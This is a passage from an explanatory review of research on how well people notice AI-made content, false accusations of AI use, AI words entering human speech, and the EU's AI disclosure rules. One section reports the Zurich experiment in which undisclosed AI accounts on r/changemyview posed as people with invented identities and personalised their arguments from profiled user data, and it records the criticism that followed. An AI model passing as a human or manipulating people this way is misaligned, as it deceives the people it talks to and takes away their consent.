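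The comparison leaves out silence, though, and an apology admits the misconduct, so the deepfake claim may have done better mainly because the apology was so damaging. The statistical analysis partly supports this, because the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the claim's advantage. A plain denial that didn't mention deepfakes might have worked just as well. The participants also had no vote or loyalty at stake, and the claim didn't affect their general trust in the media.

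These experiments show that the liar's dividend exists for written reports and may exist for video, but they don't show that exposure to AI makes it larger. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that it will, because the more common people believe fabrication is, the more credible a denial becomes. Researchers could test this by showing people the same unfamiliar videos and the same denials every few years.

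Some people dismiss real videos as fake even when the person shown doesn't dispute them. In January 2021, Donald Trump shared a video in which he conceded the 2020 election, and some of his supporters suggested it was a deepfake.

### Who gets accused

False alarms often hurt the people with the least power to answer them. Ternovski and colleagues describe a case in which police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off their squad. Forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation in the video, and the officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

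Most accusations are less dramatic and concern writing or art. A teenager quoted in *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) spent hours on an analysis for Reddit and got comments such as "holy ai". The teenager wanted to know how to convince someone that the writing was real.

People whose natural writing style resembles what others expect from AI are especially vulnerable to false accusations of using it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor falsely accused of using AI to write emails. The professor blamed the accusation on being autistic and called it a common experience among autistic people. An autistic student whose professor falsely accused her thought her "formulaic" prose might look like AI. These are individual accounts, so they can't show how much more often autistic people face such accusations.

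Citing earlier work, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that the pressure on artists and authors to avoid AI has hit Black and other nonwhite authors especially hard. Newcomers also run a higher risk of accusation because they haven't yet developed a recognisable style or a body of past work they can point to in their defence.

Suspicion also takes up the time of people who haven't been accused yet. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of artists who sell digital work on commission, found that the artists kept sketches, project files and recordings in case they had to prove the work was theirs. Their communities settle disputes with an "AI duidu", in which the artist draws live. Participants weren't convinced it was foolproof. One wanted somebody to watch the artist in person, because a camera doesn't show everything.

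According to *Dream machine* (2026), some students record hours of typing and more than a thousand revisions to prove that they wrote their essays. They were mainly defending themselves against detection software that had wrongly flagged their work, so their experience is weak evidence about human suspicion. But it shows how much work an innocent person may have to do after a false alarm, whatever caused it. False alarms may also become more common if people's own writing becomes more like AI's.

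None of these reports gives the share of accusations that are false. They also don't show whether the accusers had unusually high exposure to AI, or whether they would have accused the same people of plagiarism ten years ago.

### When more suspicion is reasonable

Someone who grows more suspicious as AI content spreads may simply be responding to the facts. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* cites an estimate that 35% of new websites are AI-generated or AI-assisted. Dibia cites research finding that more than half of the new books released on Amazon in 2025 contained AI text. Someone who judged these websites and books as if they had appeared in 2019 would make many avoidable mistakes.

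Signal detection theory can say how suspicious a person should be. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is

c = ln(share of real items ÷ share of AI items) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With equal shares, the best c is 0. As the share of AI items rises above half, the best c becomes negative, so people ought to say "AI" more readily.

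The r/RealOrAI challenges had 166 real items and 119 AI items, so with a d′ of 1.27, the best c was about +0.26. The community was too suspicious for these challenges. Its c was −0.20, which would have been best if about 56% of the items had been AI. Members could hardly have known they were too suspicious, because most posts on the forum are requests for help with no verified answer, and AI may be more common among those posts.

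This extra suspicion lowered the community's accuracy by only about two percentage points, from the roughly 74% it would have reached with the best criterion. Using that criterion would mainly have changed the kind of mistakes the community made. It would have wrongly flagged about 31 real items instead of 55, but missed about 42 AI items instead of 24.

In the book reviews Dibia studied, reviewers suspected AI most often in books about generative AI, many of which were self-published. AI may have written more of these books than of others, which would justify the suspicion. But reading about chatbots may also lead disappointed readers to suspect AI. Dibia couldn't establish how many of the books contained AI text, so we can't use the reviews to distinguish between the two explanations.

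More suspicion is reasonable only where the share of AI content has risen. People who hear that AI fills new websites have learned little about whether a relative's photos or a courtroom recording are real. The warning in Ternovski's experiments gave no information about how common deepfakes were, and political deepfakes were rare at the time. In some settings, people are probably not suspicious enough, since they seldom consider that an everyday message might be written by AI.

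A verdict of "AI" is also much less likely to be right where AI is rare. If half the items in a collection were AI, someone with the forum's hit and false-alarm rates would be right about 71% of the time when they called an item AI. If only a tenth were AI, they would be right about 21% of the time, and nearly four in five of the items they called AI would be real.

The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally bad. Mistaking an AI picture of a sunset for a photograph does little harm, but a student may fail a course because a teacher mistook an honest essay for AI. A high share of AI essays gives the teacher a good reason to ask how a student worked, but it doesn't show which students cheated. If 30% of essays were AI-written and the teacher judged as well as the forum does, about half of the accusations would be wrong. Among students whose natural style set off false alarms twice as often,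 about two-thirds of the accusations would be wrong.

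## Do people notice AI when nobody has asked them to look?

People rarely seem to suspect AI in everyday messages unless someone raises the possibility. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments on this by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, who did not ask anyone to look for AI.

In the first, run in November 2024, 647 US adults imagined getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a close friend, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness.

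The experiment randomly varied what people learned about the email's origin. The table shows each group's average impression of Alex, on a scale where 0 is the average of all participants.

| What participants learned | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | +0.39 |
| It could be Alex or a chatbot | +0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who learned nothing about the email's origin liked Alex as much as people who believed Alex had written it. These ratings measure suspicion indirectly, but they are fairly sensitive to it, because knowing about the chatbot lowered them so much. If someone who sees a 10% chance of AI lowers their rating by 10% of the full penalty, then the best estimate of the average chance people saw in the no-information group is zero, and the upper end of the confidence interval is about 6%.

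By the same reasoning, people who read that it could be either acted as if the chance of AI was about 19%. They may have thought AI was that unlikely, or they may have given Alex the benefit of the doubt because wrongly accusing a friend can seem worse than being fooled. If they gave Alex the benefit of the doubt, the no-information group may have done so too, and may have been a little more suspicious than its ratings suggest.

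Participants knew that AI messages were common. When the researchers asked at the end, they guessed on average that 32% of Americans used chatbots to write or edit messages at least once a week. That belief doesn't seem to have affected how they judged Alex. (Zhu and Molnar argue that people underestimate such use, because 46% of the sample had done it in the past two weeks. But people who take online surveys may use chatbots more than other Americans do.)

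Seven months later, the second experiment tested 654 other US adults with new kinds of message: a social media post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner and a dating profile. The results were the same. People given no information assumed that the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. Seven more months of AI in the news and at work had apparently not made people warier, though the comparison is rough because the messages were different.

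### Heavy users trusted Alex too

People who often used AI were no more suspicious than others, although Zhu and Molnar had expected them to be. Molnar writes in The Conversation that people who used generative AI at least every other day formed essentially the same impressions as light users and non-users when they didn't know who had written the message. In the first experiment, people who used chatbots more also thought that more other people used them, but this didn't lead them to doubt a particular email.

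The evidence on heavy users is weaker than the total sample sizes suggest. They made up 22% of the first sample, so the no-information group had only about 36 of them. By a rough calculation, their rate of suspicion could have been 10 percentage points higher than other people's without the experiment detecting it.

The messages were also hypothetical. A real recipient knows how a friend usually writes and might notice a sudden change in style. An employer about to hire a nanny has more reason to be careful than a survey participant. Participants also couldn't write back to the sender. Molnar contrasts the results with universities, where checking for AI has become part of the job for many instructors and can turn into "full-on paranoia". He and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes or bad personal experiences make people more vigilant.

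### The price of admitting it

People who learned that a chatbot had written the email judged Alex harshly, using words such as "lazy" and "insincere". Their ratings were about 1.7 standard deviations below those of people who believed Alex had written it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group rated Alex lower than about 95% of the second group did. In the later experiment, people thought that senders who used AI had made less mental effort and expressed their true feelings less accurately. These two beliefs statistically accounted for the whole penalty.

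Zhu and Molnar tested only messages that AI had written entirely, but Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty for AI-assisted communication as well. Openness about being an AI may also put people off in public debate. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI account that commented on YouTube videos and openly admitted to being an AI. Its developers thought this had probably discouraged some users.

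The penalty gives senders a good reason to keep quiet, so recipients seldom find out that a thoughtful message came from a chatbot.

### Finding out too late

A warning may help most if it comes before the conversation. In the small study by Kober and colleagues, women who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were 33 percentage points more accurate than women who didn't. The women without a warning had no reason to ask test questions or watch for odd replies during the chat, so they had to judge from what they happened to remember.

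That explanation is a guess, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even if all 21 participants contributed to both figures, the method Ramos used gives overlapping ranges of roughly 65–95% accuracy for the warned condition and 32–71% for the other.

People can notice a machine without being warned if it is clumsy enough. In *A truly human interface*, an experiment from 2015, 41 adults each talked for ten minutes with one of three early chatbots, believing they were talking to another research participant. Twenty-one read the chatbot's replies as text, and the other 20 sat opposite a young woman who spoke them aloud. Most people who met the woman didn't sense anything robotic, unlike those who read the text. The same three chatbots supplied the words in both versions, so a human face was apparently enough to stop people from suspecting a machine.

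### Forgetting which facts came from AI

Even when people are shown the source, they may not remember that it was AI. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, had 101 German speakers imagine that they were preparing for a pub quiz. The participants read 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three with content written by people, like Wikipedia. They then took a surprise test, in which they had to tell the 84 statements from 42 new ones and name the site where they had read each one.

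People who name the wrong source for a fact may still remember what kind of source it was. Someone who has forgotten that a fact came from ChatGPT, but remembers that it came from an AI, will guess Gemini rather than Wikipedia. Metzger and colleagues used a statistical model to separate such memories from lucky guesses. They estimated that people who had forgotten the exact site had a 0% chance of remembering its kind if it was an AI site, and a 12% chance if it was a human one.

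The difference between 0% and 12% could be chance, because each estimate has a standard error of five or six percentage points. People rarely remembered the exact site (1% of the time for AI sites and 5% for human ones), although they recognised the statements well. They may have ignored where the facts came from, whether the source was AI or not. Metzger and colleagues plan to repeat the study with more prominent sources.

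People also lose track of what they made with AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), 184 participants came up with ideas and developed them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were worse at recalling the source of an idea or text if they had used AI. So using AI may not leave people with a reliable set of examples they remember as AI text. They could still learn a chatbot's typical patterns while working with it and later forget which draft contained them.

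### Four months on r/changemyview

A University of Zurich team ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts in debates on Reddit's r/changemyview for four months, between November 2024 and March 2025, and reported that no user objected. The forum has almost four million users, who post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments, which the moderators released after the experiment.

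For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies and another model chose the best. A researcher checked it for harmful content, and the account posted it after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes. Some replies used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from earlier posts. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an invented identity or life experience. The accounts' personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

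According to the draft report *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". Depending on how the models had produced them, between 9% and 18% of the AI comments earned a delta, the forum's award for changing someone's mind, compared with about 3% of human comments.

But the lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody suspected anything. The forum's Rule 3 seems to discourage users from accusing each other of being AI. When the moderators revealed the experiment in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to explain that the rule didn't stop people from discussing the fake accounts. Users who had doubts may have kept them to themselves or stopped replying. The researchers also wrote their draft while the experiment was still running.

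By the time the moderators published their list, Reddit had removed all but 13 of the accounts for breaking its terms of service. It is unclear what had drawn Reddit's attention to them. Its chief legal officer said the company learned of the experiment only after it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

Users also had little evidence to judge by, because the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions and a reader would usually see just one. Each account had posted about 45 comments on average, but to find a pattern someone would have had to open an account's history and compare them, which few people do after reading one reasonable argument.

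Critics condemned the experiment mainly because the researchers had manipulated people without their consent. The moderators said they would have refused permission because the forum bans undisclosed AI. They also objected to the invented victims and the profiling, and to the researchers' switch to personalised arguments without consulting the university's ethics commission again. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but argued that the topic was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, although it considered the risks minimal.

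Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, who asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. In April 2025, a large community learned from the announcement that AI had fooled it, which is feedback that people usually lack. If such news makes people warier, the moderators should have received more private reports of suspected AI afterwards, including reports about real people. Counting those reports would be one way to measure the answer to Gilbert's question.

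This case can't show how often AI agents pass unnoticed elsewhere. The researchers told the moderators about these accounts, but if other operators stay silent and nobody catches them, their accounts can't be studied.

### Why people don't think of AI

One explanation is truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine. According to the theory, people assume others are honest until something triggers doubt, such as an obvious motive to lie, strange behaviour or a warning from a third person. This assumption usually works well, because most communication is honest and nobody has time to check everything.

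Sending an AI-written message isn't necessarily a lie, so the theory has to be extended slightly: people assume by default that a sender's words are the sender's own. Zhu and Molnar's results fit this. Mentioning that a chatbot might have written the email lowered the ratings, even though it gave people no evidence about that email. If they had already been considering the possibility, the reminder should have made less difference. But people may also prefer to think well of those close to them. Participants guessed that 25% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues used AI for messages every week, compared with 32% of Americans in general.

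People may also miss AI because they think it is rare. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. One reason is that they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, which is sensible if most alarms would be false. For example, suppose a person with a d′ of 2 always uses the cut-off that gives the most correct answers. With the same ability throughout, they would catch 84% of AI items when half of all items are AI, 32% when 5% are, and about 10% when 1% are.

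AI messages are no longer rare, but they can seem rare to people who never find out which ones they received. That makes the rare-target effect plausible in daily life, but none of the experiments on AI described here tested it by varying the share of AI items. The effect also applies to people who are at least partly looking for a target, and Zhu and Molnar's participants don't seem to have been looking at all.

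Habituation would be a more direct effect of exposure. People respond less to things they encounter repeatedly, so someone who reads chatbot prose every day may stop finding it unusual. If so, heavy users should be less suspicious than other people. Zhu and Molnar found no such difference, but their study could hardly have detected one, because even people who never used AI showed almost no suspicion. A proper test would start with suspicious people, such as teachers marking essays, and follow them for a year or more.

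Heavy users of AI penalised disclosed AI use slightly less. They may have got used to AI, or may be reluctant to condemn something they do themselves. Suspicion can also grow with time, as it did on r/RealOrAI, but its members had gone there to look for AI.

### Treating a chatbot like a person

People who talk to chatbots every day may thank them, confide in them or feel close to them without taking them for people. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants believed the AI was human. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people shared more about themselves when they thought they were talking to a person. So people respond differently to a machine depending on whether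 they believe it is human.

Knowing that a partner is artificial doesn't necessarily prevent deep attachment, though, as The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections* points out. People can also mistake AI for a person without forming any bond, as users of r/changemyview apparently did with AI accounts after reading a single comment.

Long use of chatbots could therefore make people warmer towards AI without making them easier to fool. It might even make them harder to fool, because someone who has had a moving conversation with a chatbot has good reason to know that sympathy and fluency don't prove there is a person behind them. Heavy users still seemed to care whether a human had written a message, although talking to machines all day could make people indifferent to that. They didn't suspect that AI had written Alex's email, but they thought less of Alex when they learned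 about the chatbot.

### Why skilled readers may still miss AI

Frequent users are good at recognising AI text when asked, but they can still miss most of it when nobody asks, because they rarely suspect it. Suppose an editor recognises 93% of AI texts when checking for them, but checks only one message in twenty. They will catch less than 5% of the AI messages. A less skilled reader who recognises 57% but checks one message in five will catch about 11%, though with many more false alarms among the messages they check.

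This calculation assumes that people wonder at random whether a message came from AI, which is too simple. An editor who knows that chatbots overuse certain words may start to wonder when she sees one of them. Her skill at recognizing AI writing therefore also prompts her to suspect it, and this will happen more often with AI messages than with human ones.

Zhu and Molnar's experiments can't show how often this happens, because their frequent users were a different kind from Russell's. Zhu and Molnar counted the days on which people used AI for any purpose, including asking a chatbot for a recipe. Russell's experts all worked with language, and they judged articles about three times as long as the emails.

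Researchers could test this by asking editors of AI text, other heavy AI users and non-users to shortlist job applicants based on their cover letters, without mentioning AI. They could record who brought up AI unprompted and about which letters, then ask everyone to sort a new set of letters into AI-written and human-written. This would measure both wariness and detection ability in the same people.

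## Are people starting to write and speak like AI?

AI could also become harder to recognise because people start to sound like it. Suppose a reader has learned that chatbots overuse a certain word. If people start using that word more, the reader will mistake more human writing for AI. The reader's false-alarm rate will rise and d′ will fall, even though the reader judges text the same way as before.

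A word is evidence of AI writing only if AI uses it more than people do. Its likelihood ratio is the share of AI texts that contain it divided by the share of human texts that do. When readers see the word, they can multiply the odds that the text is AI by this ratio to get the new odds. The table tracks an invented word in a collection of articles, half of them by AI, so the odds start at 1 to 1.

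| | Human articles with the word | AI articles with the word | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an article with the word is AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1% | 20% | 20 | 95% |
| People adopt the word | 4% | 20% | 5 | 83% |
| The generator drops it instead | 1% | 2% | 2 | 67% |
| Both happen | 4% | 2% | 0.5 | 33% |

If people adopt the word and the generator keeps using it, the word is still a fairly good cue to AI in this collection. It would be much less useful where AI is rare. If only a tenth of the articles were AI, adoption would cut the chance that an article containing the word is AI (the last column) from 69% to 36%. If the generator also drops the word, it becomes a weak sign of a human author, and anyone who still treats it as a sign of AI will usually be wrong about the articles that contain it.

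### "Delve" in unscripted speech

Written text is poor evidence that people have adopted AI's style, because a chatbot may have written or polished it. Researchers have therefore turned to speech. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words such as "significant" had become more common in talks at machine learning conferences. But speakers often script their talks, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

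Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues conducted the largest study of unscripted speech, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended it to April 2026. They had GPT models edit human texts and noted which words the models added, with "delve" ranking first. They then counted how many of 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted contained each word.

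The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by building a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid. In the six years before ChatGPT's release, use of the blend had followed the same trend as use of "delve". The table shows how far the actual use of "delve" was above or below the blend.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
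|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

Sports podcasts showed no rise. The size of the increase in science and technology podcasts is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 22% to 63%), but the increase probably isn't due to chance. Use of "delve" differed from its prediction by more than that of any of 100 comparison words, relative to how well the blend had fitted each word beforehand. Applying the same analysis to 360,445 academic talks on YouTube gave a similar result.

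Of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their blends, 13 of them clearly so, and 8 became less common. When Yakura and colleagues reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, these words showed no such acceleration.

This makes ordinary language change an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, though it could still explain any particular word. The use of one word can start growing faster for unrelated reasons, but it would be odd for so many to do so just after ChatGPT appeared. A bigger problem is that some of the speech may not have been spontaneous. The classifier was wrong about 10% of the time, and a host may read out questions that a chatbot wrote.

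A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), is less conclusive. It compared about 11 million words of conversation from before 2022 with 11 million from after it, taking equal numbers of episodes from each of 17 podcasts. On average, 20 AI-favoured words became about 23% more common, compared with 3% for 87 of their synonyms. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which could be chance. "Crucial" became 25% less common, although it was one of the words that helped expert readers recognise AI writing in the experiment by Russell and colleagues.

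Anderson and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the average rise. Their test accounts for chance variation in how often speakers used each word, but not for words becoming more or less common for reasons other than AI's influence on language. "Align" rose, for instance, perhaps because podcasts now discuss aligning AI with human values. A rough calculation that treats the 20 words as a sample of AI-favoured words gives a p-value of about 0.02. Anderson and colleagues also point out that many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so AI may have sped up an existing trend.

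### Picking up a chatbot's words

People can pick up words from a chatbot. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used the same word from a pair of synonyms, such as "cup" rather than "mug". The researchers chose the word at random. After the game and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

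People pick up words from human partners in much the same way, but with AI, millions of people are talking to the same few chatbots. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also cites research in which people matched a partner's vocabulary more closely when they believed the partner was a computer. Still, the experiment covered one session and used everyday words, so it can't show whether a habit picked up this way lasts for months.

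### Text that people had AI write

The changes are far larger in writing than in speech. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), the share of academic articles containing "intricate" rose more than eightfold, from 1.6% in 2022 to 13.5% in 2024. In the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied, "intricate" rose by 47%, which again could be chance. The two measures aren't the same, but a gap this wide suggests that most of the change in writing came from authors who had AI write or edit their text.

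Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, separated students' use of AI from its effect on their later writing. They had 211 students write an essay in a supervised room, and allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI. The detector Pangram flagged 6.6% of the text from students who weren't allowed AI, and 22 percentage points more from those who were. A week later, everyone wrote another essay without AI, and the difference had shrunk to 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Graders gave somewhat higher marks for style and clarity to the later essays of students who had been allowed AI, so the first session may have affected how they wrote, even though it didn't make their unaided writing look more like AI to the detector.

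Detection scores may be misleading if a study treats all abstracts from 2025 as human. Readers might call more of them AI than abstracts from 2019 because they correctly notice that a chatbot polished some of the newer ones, but the study would count those answers as errors. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that language models had modified as much as 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024.

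### Why "delve" went away

"Delve" began to disappear from the abstracts of scientific preprints around April 2024, weeks after researchers publicly identified it as a ChatGPT word. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, think the publicity made authors embarrassed to use it. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common. It is such an ordinary word that it hardly makes anyone suspicious, which also makes it a poor cue for recognising AI writing.

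The models' use of "delve" also changed. Yakura and colleagues compared human-written abstracts with versions edited by AI models. The odds that an abstract contained the word were about 380 times as high after editing by GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 times as high with GPT-4-turbo and 40 times as high with GPT-4o. With GPT-5 they were only 0.7 times as high, so the word had become a slight sign of a human author.

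New models alone don't explain why people started saying the word less, though. If people had only stopped picking it up from chatbots, its use should have returned to the level expected without ChatGPT. In most kinds of podcast it fell below that level, which suggests that people were avoiding the word, although some of these gaps are small enough to be chance.

When people stop using "delve" in their own writing, the word becomes a stronger sign of AI models that still use it. But if people who use AI delete the word from drafts or tell the chatbot to avoid it, readers can't use it to spot that text. Geng and Trotta found that telling GPT-4o-mini to avoid four words typical of AI text made it use them less often but didn't eliminate them.

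Other AI-associated terms besides "delve" have also become less common. Of 80 such terms in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, 30 declined in 2025. But new cues can replace the old ones. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that most of the newer models it tested strongly preferred "furthermore".

### Does a more uniform style outlast the tool?

AI could also make people harder to tell from machines by making them write more like one another. People often do write more alike while using it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) ran an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, and found that AI suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. The effect can be small. Among 47 participants in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*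 (2026), seeing an AI suggestion raised word overlap with it from 0.093 to 0.108, on a scale where 1 means an identical vocabulary.

Editing an AI draft doesn't fully restore a person's own style. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found that even after people edited AI drafts to sound like themselves, the drafts were more uniform than their unaided writing. The edited drafts were also more similar to other people's edited drafts than to the editor's own unaided writing.

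There is much less evidence about what happens after people stop using AI, and the two relevant experiments had different results. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who used AI wrote essays that were no more alike than the control group's, either with AI or a week later without it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found a lasting effect among 61 students, about half of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five days. A month later, all the students listed unusual uses for a sponge without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group's answers had an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the others, although the groups had started out almost equal.

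Liu and colleagues measured the similarity of ideas rather than style. People may remember the kinds of idea ChatGPT suggested and still phrase them in their own way, in which case a reader looking for AI prose would not notice any influence. The follow-up also used a single object and few students. Five days of use may have more effect than one session, but both are far shorter than the years of daily use that would be most likely to change someone's style.

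### Do synthetic faces change what looks real?

One possible explanation of hyperrealism is that synthetic faces are shifting people's sense of what a normal face looks like. That would be a change in the observer rather than in the people observed. There is little evidence for this explanation. Nobody seems to have shown people large numbers of unlabelled synthetic faces and then tested whether their judgements of real and AI faces had changed.

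The closest evidence is about attractiveness. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 570 Americans to assess job applicants shown with photographs. All participants saw the same twelve real faces. Some also saw eight attractive AI-generated faces mixed in with these, while the others saw eight more real faces. Participants who saw the AI faces put 72.5% of the twelve shared applicants through to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group, and rated those twelve as slightly less trustworthy.

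So seeing a few synthetic faces can change how people judge real ones within minutes. But Alvero and colleagues deliberately chose very attractive AI faces, which were rated 5.75 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.99 for the real ones. Older experiments without AI found that looking at very attractive people makes others seem less attractive. Participants also didn't have to say which faces were real, and they could find an applicant less attractive by comparison while still believing the applicant was a real person.

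### How much could this lower detection?

There is no direct evidence that people's adoption of AI language has made anyone worse at detecting AI. It could in principle, and a similar problem affects detection software. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested detectors on human text from 2010 to 2020, before ChatGPT. Detectors trained on older human writing increasingly misclassified newer writing as AI because human writing had changed. Human readers have an advantage over these detectors because they keep reading new human writing and can adjust.

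Tests on more recent text are harder to interpret. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), two commercial detectors flagged 14.9% and 8.9% of original texts from 2023 to 2025, but some of the writers may have used AI without saying so. The 6.6% that Pangram flagged among Contractor and Reyes's supervised students is better evidence of human text that looks like AI. But a few of those students may have broken the rules, and there is no similar figure from before ChatGPT for comparison.

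The changes in speech suggest that people's adoption of AI-favoured words would have little effect on readers' ability to tell AI writing from human writing. Suppose a reader judges an article to be AI-written whenever it contains a word from a list of AI favourites, and that 90% of AI articles and 10% of human articles contain at least one. Podcast use of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most typically peaked at about 50% above the level expected without ChatGPT. If people's writing changed by as much, and the words occurred independently, about 15% of human articles would contain one. With equal numbers of human and AI articles, the reader's accuracy would fall from 90% to about 88%. If the AI model instead stopped overusing the words, accuracy would fall to 50%.

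Real readers also use other cues, and the frequency of most words hasn't shifted. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined 14,484 words in scientific papers and found that 796 had surged since 2022, 199 had declined and 71 had risen and then dropped. About 93% showed none of these patterns, even though many authors of scientific papers use AI. People might be adopting AI's sentence rhythms or ways of building an argument, which word counts miss and which could matter more to a reader.

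Essays from supervised exams would allow a direct test, because students write them without AI. Researchers could take essays on similar questions from before 2022 and from today, mix both sets with the same AI essays, and ask readers to pick out the AI ones. If readers wrongly flagged more of the recent student essays, the students' own writing would have become harder to tell from AI writing.

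## What does this mean for rules that require AI to be disclosed?

Several laws require a company to disclose its AI only if people might otherwise mistake it for a person. To follow such a law, the company has to estimate how well its users can recognize the AI without being told. Detection experiments suggest that many companies will overestimate this, especially if they assume users know AI as well as their staff do.

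The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, distinguish providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, from deployers, which use them professionally. The table summarises the current text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 50*.

| What the rule covers | Who must act | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
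| AI that interacts directly with people | Provider | Make sure people learn that they are dealing with AI | It is obvious |
| AI-generated audio, images, video and text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Help with standard editing |
| Systems that read emotions or sort people by their bodies | Deployer | Tell people that the system is operating | Some police uses |
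| Deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose that AI made or altered them | A lighter duty for art, fiction and satire |
| Text informing the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI wrote or altered it | A person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

Most of these duties began on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in July, delayed one of them for older systems. Under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), providers of generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. That date has passed, so all of Article 50 now applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

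### What counts as obvious

A provider can skip the notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. The phrase comes from EU consumer law, where courts use it to describe the average consumer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this test. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exception means.

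The provider first has to work out who is likely to meet the system, including people outside the target market, and then how well informed and observant the average member of that audience is. If the audience includes children, older people or people with disabilities, the provider must expect less of the average member. The exception applies only if that person would have "almost no doubt left", and the provider must be able to show this.

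The guidelines also don't allow a broad exception on the grounds that everyone knows about chatbots by now. People can know that AI systems exist and still not recognise one when they meet it. Zhu and Molnar's participants, for example, knew that AI messages were common but hardly suspected the emails from Alex.

The Commission's examples of obvious AI include coding assistants sold only to professional developers, office assistants for trained staff, AI built into home appliances, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game. In all of these, people can tell from the setting that they are dealing with AI, without having to recognise its prose or voice. A helpdesk chatbot on a public website doesn't count as obvious, because customers may think a person is replying.

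This is a sensible place to draw the line. Even ELIZA, a crude program, passed as the human almost a quarter of the time in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. The interrogators were choosing between two strangers and some of them were probably guessing, so a customer on a website might do better. But if ELIZA can pass that often, a provider can hardly argue that its modern chatbot's replies show that it is an AI.

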